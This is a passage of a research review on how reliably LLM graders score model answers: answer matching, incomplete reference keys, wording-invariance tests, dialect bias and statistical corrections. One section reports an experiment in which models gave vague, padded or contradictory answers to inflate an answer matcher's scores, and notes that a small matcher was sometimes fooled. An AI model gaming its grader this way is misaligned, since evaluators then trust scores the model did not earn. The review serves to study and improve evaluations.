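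Asking about each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But at those accuracies, a pi of 0.43 means the method misjudged more than a quarter of the answers. It wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected, so the overall score looked right.

No program can check answers in ordinary language this way, so two of the researchers graded free-form responses from four models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The better language-model graders that were given a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Graders without a reference answer did worse. More than 80% of the errors by DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini were wrong answers marked correct.

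Replacing multiple choice with answer matching also changed the ranking of 17 models. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably. WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped on GPQA-Diamond, while several smaller commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini, rose. Switching between three matchers caused only small changes, none statistically significant. Answer matching cost about the same as multiple choice or less, because models wrote shorter responses when they had no options to work through.

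### The questions that the comparison left out

These results cover only questions with one correct answer. The human graders judged whether each question was specific enough to answer without the options and whether it had several correct answers that differed in meaning. Chandak and colleagues kept a question only if both graders thought it was specific enough and had a unique answer.

The filtering removed much of the material. For MMLU-Pro, a language model first reduced the 12,000 questions to about 5,500 that seemed answerable without options. The human graders then kept 493 of a sample of 800. For GPQA-Diamond, they kept 126 of 198. Law, psychology and history lost many of their questions, while subjects with numerical answers lost fewer. A question about which value is at stake in a case would probably have failed the same filter, since "honesty" and "fairness" may both be right.

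The human verdicts are also limited because the questions required so much specialist knowledge that the graders could mark a response only by comparing it with the reference answer. If the reference answer was wrong or incomplete, the person and the matcher could make the same mistake, and the study would count it as agreement. The results are good evidence that language models recognise paraphrases, but they can't show how often a matcher rejects a correct answer that the test makers didn't think of.

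One solution for questions with several right answers is to give the grader all of them. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses separate grading prompts for questions with one answer, questions with several answers and ambiguous questions, and the second prompt includes every correct answer. In a sample of 50 responses per model for each type of question, the grader agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of responses to single-answer questions, 99.3% for questions with several answers and 100% for ambiguous questions. The annotator followed the same guidelines as the grader, so this check would not reveal an incomplete set of answers either.

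A single reference answer can make grading worse when there are too many good answers to list. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had LLM graders look for errors in news summaries. Giving the grader the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A grader with only the reference summary did no better than one with neither text, with balanced accuracies of 0.552 and 0.565 respectively, where 0.5 is chance. This may be because the graders treated harmless differences from the reference summary as errors. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference answer did help on questions with a single answer.

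### Testing graders against facts

Human annotators can find correct answers missing from a reference list only if they judge responses without relying on that list. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) used such judgments to compare eight existing graders with its own, FactForm. All nine scored 998 answers to factual questions from the collection that Wang and colleagues used to test string matching.

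Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 of the answers without seeing the reference answers. A third person settled disagreements, and 384 answers received a final label of correct or incorrect. The 400 included every answer on which FactForm disagreed with one of the other LLM graders, so the researchers weighted the results to represent all 998. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong in the original collection were factually correct, and about 4% of those marked correct were wrong.

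The table gives each grader's errors. Strict error is the average amount by which the scores of correct answers fall short of 1, and lenient error is the average score of wrong answers. For a yes-or-no grader, these are the shares of correct and wrong answers that it misjudges. Balanced error is the average of the two.

| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | .821 | .010 | .416 |
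| Token F1 | .666 | .069 | .368 |
| Containment | .284 | .058 | .171 |
| BEM | .153 | .395 | .274 |
| PEDANTS | .164 | .318 | .241 |
| LLM grader, five-point scale | .161 | .071 | .116 |
| LLM grader, any score from 0 to 1 | .169 | .062 | .116 |
| LLM grader, yes or no | .198 | .027 | .112 |
| FactForm | .082 | .073 | .077 |

The three ordinary LLM graders, which had the reference list in their prompts, made two to seven times as many strict errors as lenient ones. The trained classifiers BEM and PEDANTS made mostly lenient errors. In earlier development work on 624 answers, a yes-or-no LLM grader made 66 strict errors and only 5 lenient ones. Most of the strict errors were on questions with incomplete reference answers.

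Some reference answers were also out of date. For the question "What is the largest city in Ohio?", the list contained only versions of "Cleveland", so the yes-or-no grader rejected "Columbus", which is now correct.

Other studies have found the same tendency. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), human raters and an LLM grader both marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The grader wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, which gives it a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. GPT-4o's accuracy was 62% according to the grader and 72% according to the human raters. Some of the rejected answers were factually consistent with the official answer but less specific.

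Whether such rejections are errors depends on the rule that human annotators follow. The guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024) require annotators to mark "December" wrong if the reference answer is "December 20". Under that rule, a grader would be right to reject an answer less specific than the reference.

Answer keys written by language models also leave out correct answers. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), an LLM evaluator reviewed 2,586 failed responses to open questions with such keys. It attributed 316 failures to keys that omitted a correct answer and 33 to keys that included a wrong one. The ratio is only a rough guide, because a second run on these questions reproduced only 25% of the evaluator's "fail" verdicts, compared with at least 96% of its "pass" verdicts. Rerunning the grader on rejected answers would be an easy way to find cases that need human attention.

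### A grader that looks up the answer

FactForm accepts responses that match the reference answer and looks for other evidence about the rest. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads only the question and writes up to three search queries for Wikipedia. A second call turns the retrieved passages into a short factual note, or reports that they don't settle the question.
2. The grader receives the question, the reference answers, the note and the response, and fills in a form. It records whether the response commits to one answer, how that answer relates to the reference answers, what the note implies about it, and whether it contains a false statement about the thing asked. If neither the reference answers nor the note settles the matter, the grader uses its own knowledge.
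3. A program converts the form into a score. A reference match gets 1. A different answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. An answer that only the grader's own knowledge supports gets 0.75, and a response offering several candidates gets 0.25. A false statement about the thing asked cuts the score to a quarter. The grader's overall estimate that the answer is correct makes up 10% of the final score.

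The grader sees the same note for every response to a question, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence which evidence it sees. The note can still be wrong or badly worded. One note described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9 on the Beaufort scale, so FactForm accepted "9" when the correct answer was 8.

Both the note and the form seem to help. Without the note, FactForm's strict error rose from .082 to .115, still below the ordinary LLM graders' error. Adding the note to the ordinary graders' prompts reduced their balanced errors by almost .02.

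FactForm's advantage came entirely from answers the original collection had marked wrong. On answers the collection had marked correct, the yes-or-no grader had a lower balanced error than FactForm (.192 compared with .244). Feng and colleagues conclude that matching is hard to outperform when the reference answers are complete and current. FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer as an ordinary LLM grader. The main results used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the grader. With GPT-6.1 Terra instead, FactForm did not have a lower balanced error than the ordinary graders on the 285 answers that all of them scored.

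The method can't be applied directly to values, because no encyclopedia article settles whether fairness is at stake in the sale of a particular car. But test makers could still prepare evidence before seeing any responses, by having several people independently read the case and write down every value they think it raises, with reasons. The grader could then consult these notes whenever a response did not match the reference answer.

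### How exact match reversed a choice

Grading errors can affect more than which model scores highest. Feng and colleagues studied the choice of a *confidence rule*, which assigns each of a model's answers a probability of being correct. The simplest rule uses the probability the model states. Models are often overconfident, so developers may instead adjust these probabilities using answers they have already graded. They then keep the rule with the lowest *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong).

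In a pilot study, two models answered 300 questions. The researchers used exact-match labels to fit the adjustments and choose the rules, then tested the chosen rules on 141 other answers that people had judged correct or incorrect. With exact-match labels, the chosen rules had a Brier score 0.239 lower (better) than the models' stated confidence, but with the human verdicts their score was 0.103 higher (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166).

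One answer shows how this happened. The model was certain of it, so its stated confidence was 1.00, while an adjusted rule gave 0.72. The answer was correct, but exact match marked it wrong:

| Label | Squared error of stated confidence | Squared error of adjusted rule | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match: 0 | (1.00 − 0)² = 1.00 | (0.72 − 0)² = 0.52 | adjusted |
| Human: 1 | (1.00 − 1)² = 0 | (0.72 − 1)² = 0.08 | stated |

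More generally, let p_a and p_b be the probabilities that rules a and b give an answer, s the grader's label and Y the human one. Replacing the human labels with the grader's changes the difference between the two Brier scores by the average of

−2(p_a − p_b)(s − Y)

An answer has no effect on the comparison if the grader labels it correctly or if the two rules give it the same probability. For the answer in the table, with a as the adjusted rule, the result is −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, which shifts the comparison in favour of the adjusted rule. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so every error favoured whichever rule was less confident.

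If a system gave only answers with at least 0.8 confidence, using the chosen rules instead of the stated confidence would withhold 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. The effect was much weaker in a second study with 255 new questions, where the chosen rule was worse by 0.017 under the human verdicts and the interval included zero. The formula holds for any grader, but it is still unclear how often such reversals happen in practice.

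### Grading without a reference answer

Omitting the reference answer avoids the problem of incomplete lists, but it tends to make graders too lenient. The errors that Chandak and colleagues found are one piece of evidence for this. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) ran experiments in three languages, varying whether the prompt included a reference answer and where it appeared. Feng and colleagues cite their work as evidence that graders without a reference answer give too much credit to wrong answers.

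One reason LLM graders disagree with humans is that the grader may not know the answer. *No Free Labels* (2025) compared LLM graders with financial professionals, who wrote difficult questions about business and finance and judged 1,200 responses. Without a reference answer, the graders agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. Giving the graders reference answers written by the experts largely removed this problem.

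A response can also seem good because the grader has nothing to compare it with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 LLM graders on responses to 5,000 prompts. Their ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, which made it hard to tell good responses from mediocre ones. The graders rated general quality, so the effect may be smaller for yes-or-no verdicts on short answers.

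A grader model may not follow the reference answer it is given. Dongryeol Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that grading became unreliable when the reference answer conflicted with what the grader had learned in training. This matters for tests that deliberately use an unusual standard. If a test treats "loyalty" as the correct value in a case where most people would choose "honesty", the grader's scores may partly reflect its training instead of the reference answer.

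A grader that only matches answers against a list will reject correct answers missing from the list, while a grader with no list will often accept a wrong answer that sounds plausible. Evaluators could run both on the same responses and have people check the disagreements, such as an answer of "fairness" that the matcher rejects and the other grader marks correct. They should also check a sample of the agreements, because both graders can be wrong. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether models could deliberately fool a matcher, for instance with vague or multiple answers.

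### When several graders agree

Some evaluations use several LLM graders instead of checking a single grader against human verdicts. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on questions about current news. The chatbots answered one day's questions both with and without multiple-choice options, giving 850 pairs of answers. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro then graded the free-form answers against reference answers from BBC articles. The graders' instructions were to accept paraphrases and close rounding, but not hedged non-answers.

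The three graders gave the same verdict on 805 of the 850 answers (94.7%). They disagreed mostly on heavily paraphrased answers in Russian and French, or on responses that surrounded the answer with a long explanation. The chatbots' average accuracy was between 70.2% and 71.1% depending on the grader, compared with 86.9% on multiple choice.

All three graders ranked the chatbots in the same order as the multiple-choice test. Chandak and colleagues did find changes in ranking, but they compared 17 models, some with similar scores. The lower three of the six chatbots were well separated, with multiple-choice accuracies of 90%, 85% and 69% over the whole two-week study, so moderate grading errors were unlikely to change their order. The top three were within 2 percentage points of each other, so their order could have changed more easily.

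No people graded these free-form answers, so the graders' sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated from this study. All three graders used the same reference answers, so they would share any errors those answers caused. For one question in the main study, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10 to 12%. Graders with "7%" as the reference answer would all reject "10%", even if 10% was well supported. Scores were lower for free-form answers than for multiple choice. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to the advantage of seeing the options, but strict grading could account for part of it.

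### Answers that depend on meaning

Most of these comparisons used factual questions with short answers. Grading answers that name a value in a moral dilemma may be more like grading a reading comprehension test, in which the grader must interpret what the writer meant. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's answers to ten school questions. The models agreed less with human scores on questions that required interpreting meaning, such as those about a text, than on more factual ones, such as science questions.

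Models that generate text one word at a time, like GPT, also agreed less well with people than *encoders*, which read a whole text in both directions and can't easily write one. This finding was less certain, since some versions of the analysis were consistent with no difference. Hardy warns that only the direction of these effects is reliable, not their size. The newest generative models may also do better than those in the studies, and children's spelling creates difficulties that don't arise with a chatbot's answers.

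Agreement among human scorers on a question did not predict how well the models would score it. Some questions that people scored very consistently were among the hardest for the models. Evaluators therefore need a calibration sample that covers each type of question, including the types that people score consistently, and should report the LLM grader's errors for each type separately.

A high average accuracy can also hide errors that matter. *Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) studied 53,000 answers that students in several African countries had given to an automated maths tutor. A rule-based program graded 98.7% of them correctly. The researchers then gave the misgraded answers to an LLM grader, which got 92% of them right and raised overall accuracy to 99.9%. With this change, the system misjudged lesson mastery for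 2.6% of students, down from 6.9%.

These figures show the best possible case, because Henkel and colleagues already knew from human verdicts which answers the program had misgraded. Without those verdicts, they would have had to send the LLM grader many correctly graded answers as well, and it could have introduced new errors. The results also show how a small error rate can grow when a conclusion depends on several answers at once, as when an evaluation uses a handful of cases to decide whether a model understands honesty.

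## Experiments that change only the wording

Comparing a grader with human verdicts shows how often it errs, but not why. Suppose an LLM grader rejects more long answers than short ones. It may be penalizing length, or the long answers may contain more mistakes. Researchers can separate these explanations by rewording an answer without changing its meaning and giving both versions to the same grader. Any difference between the verdicts must come from the wording or from randomness in the grader.

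*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) describes *invariance tests*, in which the change should not affect the verdict, and *directional tests*, in which the meaning changes and the verdict should move in a particular direction.

| What changes in the answer "honesty" (invented) | Altered answer | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "truthfulness" | no |
| Layout | "honesty" after two blank lines | no |
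| Length | "The value at stake is honesty, because the buyer doesn't know about the engine" | no |
| Meaning | "loyalty, not honesty" | yes |

A grader needs to pass both kinds. One that accepts everything passes every invariance test but fails the directional test in the last row.

LLM graders sometimes give different verdicts on identical text, so researchers also need to know how often that happens. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, use this measure:

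excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change on a rerun

If 9% of verdicts change after rewording and 7% change on a rerun, the wording accounts for only 2 percentage points. This subtraction can mislead when a grader is very inconsistent. A grader that answered at random would change its verdict as often on a rerun as after rewording, so its excess flip rate would be zero. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) therefore draws no conclusions about a grader on tasks where it agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

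### The Judge Reliability Harness

Researchers at RAND built software that generates such tests. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used it to test four LLM graders on about ten answers from each of three benchmarks: HarmBench and FORTRESS, which concern harmful requests, and PERSUADE, which contains school essays scored from 1 to 6. GPT-4o mini altered the answers, and another language model and a person checked them. The table shows how often each grader gave the expected score, averaged over all the tests.

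| Grader | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 74% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 62% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 61% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 62% | 53% |

Llama 4 Maverick did best on the two safety benchmarks, although it was the cheapest to run. The next table shows the graders' average performance on each test.

| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
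|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Layout (three tests) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Meaning changed to reverse the right verdict | 50% | 63% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more harm than changes in wording. This fits HarmBench and PERSUADE, but on FORTRESS the paraphrases did more harm. The first row also matters, because a grader that misjudged the original answer will probably misjudge a paraphrase too. On HarmBench and PERSUADE, the graders did at least as well on paraphrases as on exact copies, so there is no sign that paraphrasing caused errors. The drop from 83% to 58% on FORTRESS suggests that wording had an effect, but with ten answers, a single verdict moves a grader's result by 10 points.

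For the directional tests on a fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, the researchers edited records of AI agents at work, adding a violation of the rubric to 16 of them and correcting another 16. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 81% of the records correctly. But Claude caught only 69% of the added violations and passed 94% of the corrected records, while Gemini caught 88% and passed 75%. Claude's errors were mostly lenient and Gemini's mostly strict.

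Some paraphrase tests find no effect. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), LLM graders had to find the step at which an error occurred in each of 285 records. When DeepSeek V4 Pro paraphrased the reasoning at that step, GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%, both well within the range of chance. Individual verdicts may still have changed, since accuracy stays the same if as many become right as become wrong.

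### When a "synonym" changes the meaning

The value of an invariance test depends on the quality of its altered answers. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade students' answers from SciEntsBank, a collection of short science questions with reference answers. With two labels, correct and incorrect, the grader agreed with the human label 76% of the time. With five labels (correct, partly correct, contradictory, irrelevant and off-topic), agreement fell to 57% and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

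The researchers then used software to alter the answers, for instance by adding typing errors, paraphrasing them or replacing words with synonyms. Synonym replacement reduced agreement the most, while paraphrasing made almost no difference. This seems odd because a paraphrase usually changes more of the wording.

Two of the altered answers suggest an explanation. One question asked what would happen when a switch in a circuit closed, and the reference answer was "The motor will run." A student had written "The motor will go on," which the software changed to "The alarm will go off." The grader correctly rejected the new answer. In the other case, the software turned a correct explanation of why topaz is the hardest of several minerals into a garbled sentence containing the words "none others them same materials". The grader rejected that too, although it wrongly stated that the student had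 named quartz.

Deng and colleagues list both cases as false negatives, but they acknowledge that the first substitution changed the meaning. Counting answers whose meaning has changed can greatly inflate an estimate of strict errors. Suppose software rewords 100 correct answers and the grader rejects 20 of them. If the rewording made 12 of those 20 incorrect, the grader has wrongly rejected 8 of the 88 answers that are still correct, or 9% instead of 20%.

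*From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview of this type of testing, warns that even a paraphrase or a misspelling can shift the meaning. Ludwick and Hsiao recommend checking three things:

- The planned change suits the grader's criterion. Adding detail should lower a score for concision, for example, but may raise one for coverage.
- The altered text really makes the planned change.
- The expected effect on the score applies to this particular text.

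Their software, SANE, devises tests for each criterion and has language models check these conditions. They compared it with the Harness on graders of faithfulness (whether a text stays true to its source). SANE's tests ranked 11 graders in nearly the same order as a human-labelled benchmark did (rank correlation 0.85), while the Harness's ranking barely matched the benchmark's (0.10). The developers were comparing their own tool with a rival, but the result suggests that a fixed set of tests can be a poor guide to choosing a grader.

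Human checks are also worthwhile. When a language model tried to insert violations into 16 AgentHarm records, reviewers had to edit 14 of them. Small mistakes in test instructions can have large effects. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every grader look more sensitive to wording than it was.

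### Attempts to fool an answer matcher

Models might also choose their wording to gain marks, which the original work on answer matching did not test. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond in four ways:

- an ordinary answer of three to four sentences
- a verbose answer of 10 to 15 sentences
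- a vague answer that could include several possibilities if the model was unsure
- a contradictory answer, with the best option near the start and the worst near the end

Four models then compared the answers with the reference answers, and mostly scored the manipulated answers lower than the ordinary ones. The main exception was the small matcher Gemma-2-2B, which gave inflated scores on GPQA Diamond and sometimes marked every answer in a group correct. A small model from another family worked well as a matcher in earlier research, so evaluators can't choose a matcher by size alone.

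The researchers also compared yes-or-no scoring with scores from 0 to 1. On GPQA Diamond, the vague answer beat the ordinary answer to the same question in 0 to 9% of cases with yes-or-no scoring, depending on the models and the type of question, and in 13 to 49% with continuous scoring. But the two ranges are hard to compare, because a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 counts as a success on the continuous scale, while a yes-or-no score has to go from 0 to 1. Average scores also point to a small weakness in continuous scoring, since Qwen2.5-7B's vague answers scored slightly higher than its ordinary ones in seven of eight comparisons.

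This experiment did not hold the content fixed, because the models wrote a new answer each time. The prompt for vague answers even said that they didn't need to be accurate. For a question about the light that lithium ions emit, the ordinary answer gave the wavelengths as one-ninth of hydrogen's, while the vague answer left out the number, so a matcher would be right to reject it. The study is good evidence that these crude tactics don't work well, but it can't show how a matcher would treat a correct answer with unnecessary words around it.

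### Rewording the grader's instructions

The wording of the grader's own instructions can also matter. Weng and colleagues gave LLM graders records of AI agents' behaviour and a written safety policy, and asked whether the behaviour was safe. They then reworded the policy without changing what it required. Three annotators checked the rewrites for changes in six respects, including how strong each rule was and which exceptions it allowed.

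| Grader | Synonyms | Exceptions moved to the front | From a strict to a lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.6 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

The middle columns give excess flip rates in percentage points, and the last column gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. Swapping in synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not", had little effect on any grader except Gemini 3 Flash. Moving the exceptions to the front had a larger effect, possibly because it changed which rule stood out. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the group, showed no excess flips.

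In Weng and colleagues' results, making the policy more lenient changed at least three times as many verdicts as any of the equivalent rewrites, and almost all of these went from unsafe to safe, as they should. These figures don't support their claim that graders react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". Still, the equivalent rewrites had an effect of 6 to 9 points, which could decide a close comparison.

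Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 graders on 880 items, each with two versions of the instructions. Rewording the instructions reduced agreement on all four tasks. The effect on 1-to-5 coherence ratings was about three times as large as on any other task, and it was still the largest when the researchers reduced the ratings to two levels.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Five LLM graders each used five versions of every prompt. Agreement between versions, measured with Fleiss' kappa (which extends kappa to more than two sets of verdicts), averaged 0.40, compared with 0.89 for repeated runs of one prompt and 0.80 for people who worked from the reworded instructions. For scoring answers against a reference answer, agreement between versions ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B.

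Some of these prompts may differ slightly in meaning. The criterion for a response is "understandable" in one version and "clear and easy to comprehend" in another, which is arguably a higher standard. People generally rated the prompt pairs as equivalent, but the average rating was 76 out of 100. Part of the measured instability could therefore be a reasonable response to differences in meaning.

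Rewording the prompt could also change which model came first. When a grader scored four models' answers to factual questions from the SQuAD dataset, the models' positions changed in 43% of comparisons between prompts, but on one set of dialogues they never changed. Both results depend on how close the models' scores are.

One remedy is to run several versions of the prompt and keep the verdict that more than half of them produce. On one set of conversations, this gave a correlation of 0.62 with human scores, compared with 0.55 for simple averaging. But this method leaves out answers without a majority, which are probably the hardest to score. When Subasic and colleagues used the average score for those answers instead, the correlation was only 0.51.

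### Dialect and non-native phrasing

Marking down certain wording is unfair to a group if its members tend to use that wording. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 good answers to questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They produced three versions of each answer, one with grammatical errors, one with informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two LLM graders scored all the originals and variants from 1 to 10. The table shows the average drop in score for essays.

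| Change | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The grading prompt told the models to ignore grammar, style and "informal language or non-standard English", so such an instruction is not enough to prevent these losses. An informal rewrite can also weaken an essay's argument, so some of the loss may reflect content. Losses were smaller in mathematics and programming, where a grader can more easily identify the right answer. The only statistically significant one was 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics with Qwen.

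In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues found 394 student answers with grammatical features of African American English, such as "They be similar", and replaced one feature in each with its standard form. GPT-4o's average scores for the two versions differed by 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 4 (95% interval −0.13 to 0.09). Most of the corrected answers still contained other nonstandard forms or spelling errors, so the test could have missed a penalty for the dialect as a whole.

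The corrections also included at least one faulty rewrite. A student had written "no one can't pay no more than 12$", which in this dialect means nobody can pay more than $12. The corrected version stated that anyone can pay more than $12.

A second prompt told GPT-4o about the dialect and asked it not to take marks off for it. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the corrected ones. The dialect instruction may not explain the increase, because the second prompt also dropped the first prompt's requirement of a "complete explanation or justification" for full marks. Isolating the effect of the dialect instruction would require two prompts that differ only in that instruction.

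A model that writes informally could lose marks in an alignment evaluation, as these students did. The essay results are more worrying because explaining which value is at stake in a case is more like writing an essay than solving an equation.

### The wording of multiple-choice options

Multiple-choice tests avoid free-form answers, but their scores can still depend on wording. In many of them, a program calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each option and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. A model can therefore lose a mark because the correct option uses an uncommon phrase.

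*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on English material with models trained on a Spanish translation of it. The English models scored 2.7 to 3.8 points higher on MMLU's exam questions, depending on model size.

The researchers' method, ParaEval, has a language model write up to five paraphrases of every option. Each option's score is then the log-probability of its most probable wording:

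score of option i = maximum over its wordings j of log P(wording j of option i | question)

One question asks how to identify a mineral. The correct option originally read "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", but the model assigned a far higher probability to the paraphrase "Streak test". A log-probability closer to zero means a higher probability.

| Option | Original wording | Best wording |
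|---|---|---|
| Weighing | −11.6 | −11.6 |
| Testing with acid | −13.9 | −13.7 |
| Melting | −14.7 | −12.1 |
| Scraping on a tile (correct) | −28.9 | −10.6 |

The model chooses to weigh the mineral with the original wording, but chooses correctly with the best wordings. ParaEval reduced the gap between the English and Spanish models on MMLU to about half a point. The result was similar when comparing two English models, one trained on original English text and the other on the same text after translation into Spanish and back. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues, the first model led by 4.4 points with standard scoring but trailed by 1.3 with ParaEval.

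Paraphrasing every option matters, because rewording only the correct ones raised the smallest English model's accuracy on simple science questions by about 8 points. Wrong options benefit from familiar wording too, so ParaEval sometimes lowers a score. ParaEval reduced the gaps between English and Spanish by only 14 to 32% in models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. The remaining gaps may be real, since these models did not learn the same material in both languages.

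The same idea applies to answer keys for free-form questions. More reference answers and better prompts cut the gap between the smallest models from 2.2 points to almost zero on one set of factual questions, but only from 6.1 to 4.4 on another.

### How common the tested wordings are

These experiments measure how a grader scores a particular wording, but not how often that wording occurs in real answers. Suppose a grader rejects 20% of correct answers written in informal language and 5% of other correct answers. It will reject 6.5% of the correct answers from a model that writes 10% of them informally, and 17% from a model that writes 80% of them informally.

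Many of the altered texts also come from language models, whose paraphrases may be more fluent and more alike than the answers a grader scores in practice. Siedahmed and colleagues avoided this by starting from students' own answers, but they searched for particular dialect features, so their sample doesn't show how common those features are. To estimate the effect on a real evaluation, researchers would need to take a random sample of each model's answers, sort them by wording, and weight each experimental result by how often that kind of wording occurs.

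## How grading errors change an estimate or a comparison

If a grader rejects one model's wordings more often than another's, researchers who know the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model can calculate how this affects the scores and, in principle, correct them.

### From the true share to the reported score

Let θ be the share of a model's answers that are really correct. A grader marks an answer correct either because the answer is correct and the grader recognises it, or because the answer is wrong and the grader accepts it anyway. The share marked correct, p, is the sum of the two:

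p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose models A and B both name the right value in 60% of cases, and the grader's specificity is 0.95 for both. The grader marks 80% of A's correct answers as correct but only 60% of B's, because B uses rarer words such as "candour".

- Model A scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 50%.
- Model B scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 38%.

The evaluation shows a gap of 12 points between two equally good models. Adding test questions doesn't correct this error. With 1,000 answers from each model, an ordinary 95% interval for the gap would run from about 8 to 16 points, which excludes the true value of zero.

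Lee and colleagues also work out when a raw score is too high and when it is too low. It is too high if θ is below

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

and too low if θ is above this value. For their example of a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the turning point is 75%. For the stricter grader in the two-model example, it is 20% for A and 11% for B, so the grader understates the accuracy of almost any competent model.

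### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity). Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM graders, with error rates estimated from a calibration sample. The results for the two models depend on whose error rates go into the formula:

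| Scores in the worked example | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Raw score | 50% | 38% | 12 |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 44% | 16 |
| Both corrected with B's error rates | 82% | 60% | 22 |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 60% | 60% | 0 |

A shared correction makes the false gap larger because it scales up the raw gap, on the assumption that the grader's errors have shrunk a real difference.

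### Youden's J and unstable corrections

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones. If a grader has the same error rates for two models, the difference between the models' raw scores is J times the true difference. In the worked example, J is 0.75 for A's answers and 0.55 for B's.

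Dividing by J also magnifies chance errors. If J is 0.75, an error of 1 point in the raw score becomes 1.3 points in the corrected one. If J is 0.1, it becomes 10 points. Errors in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity grow in the same way. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score, with Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

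Here n is the number of answers that only the grader has scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration sample. A larger n shrinks only the first term, so running the grader on more answers can't make up for a small calibration sample.

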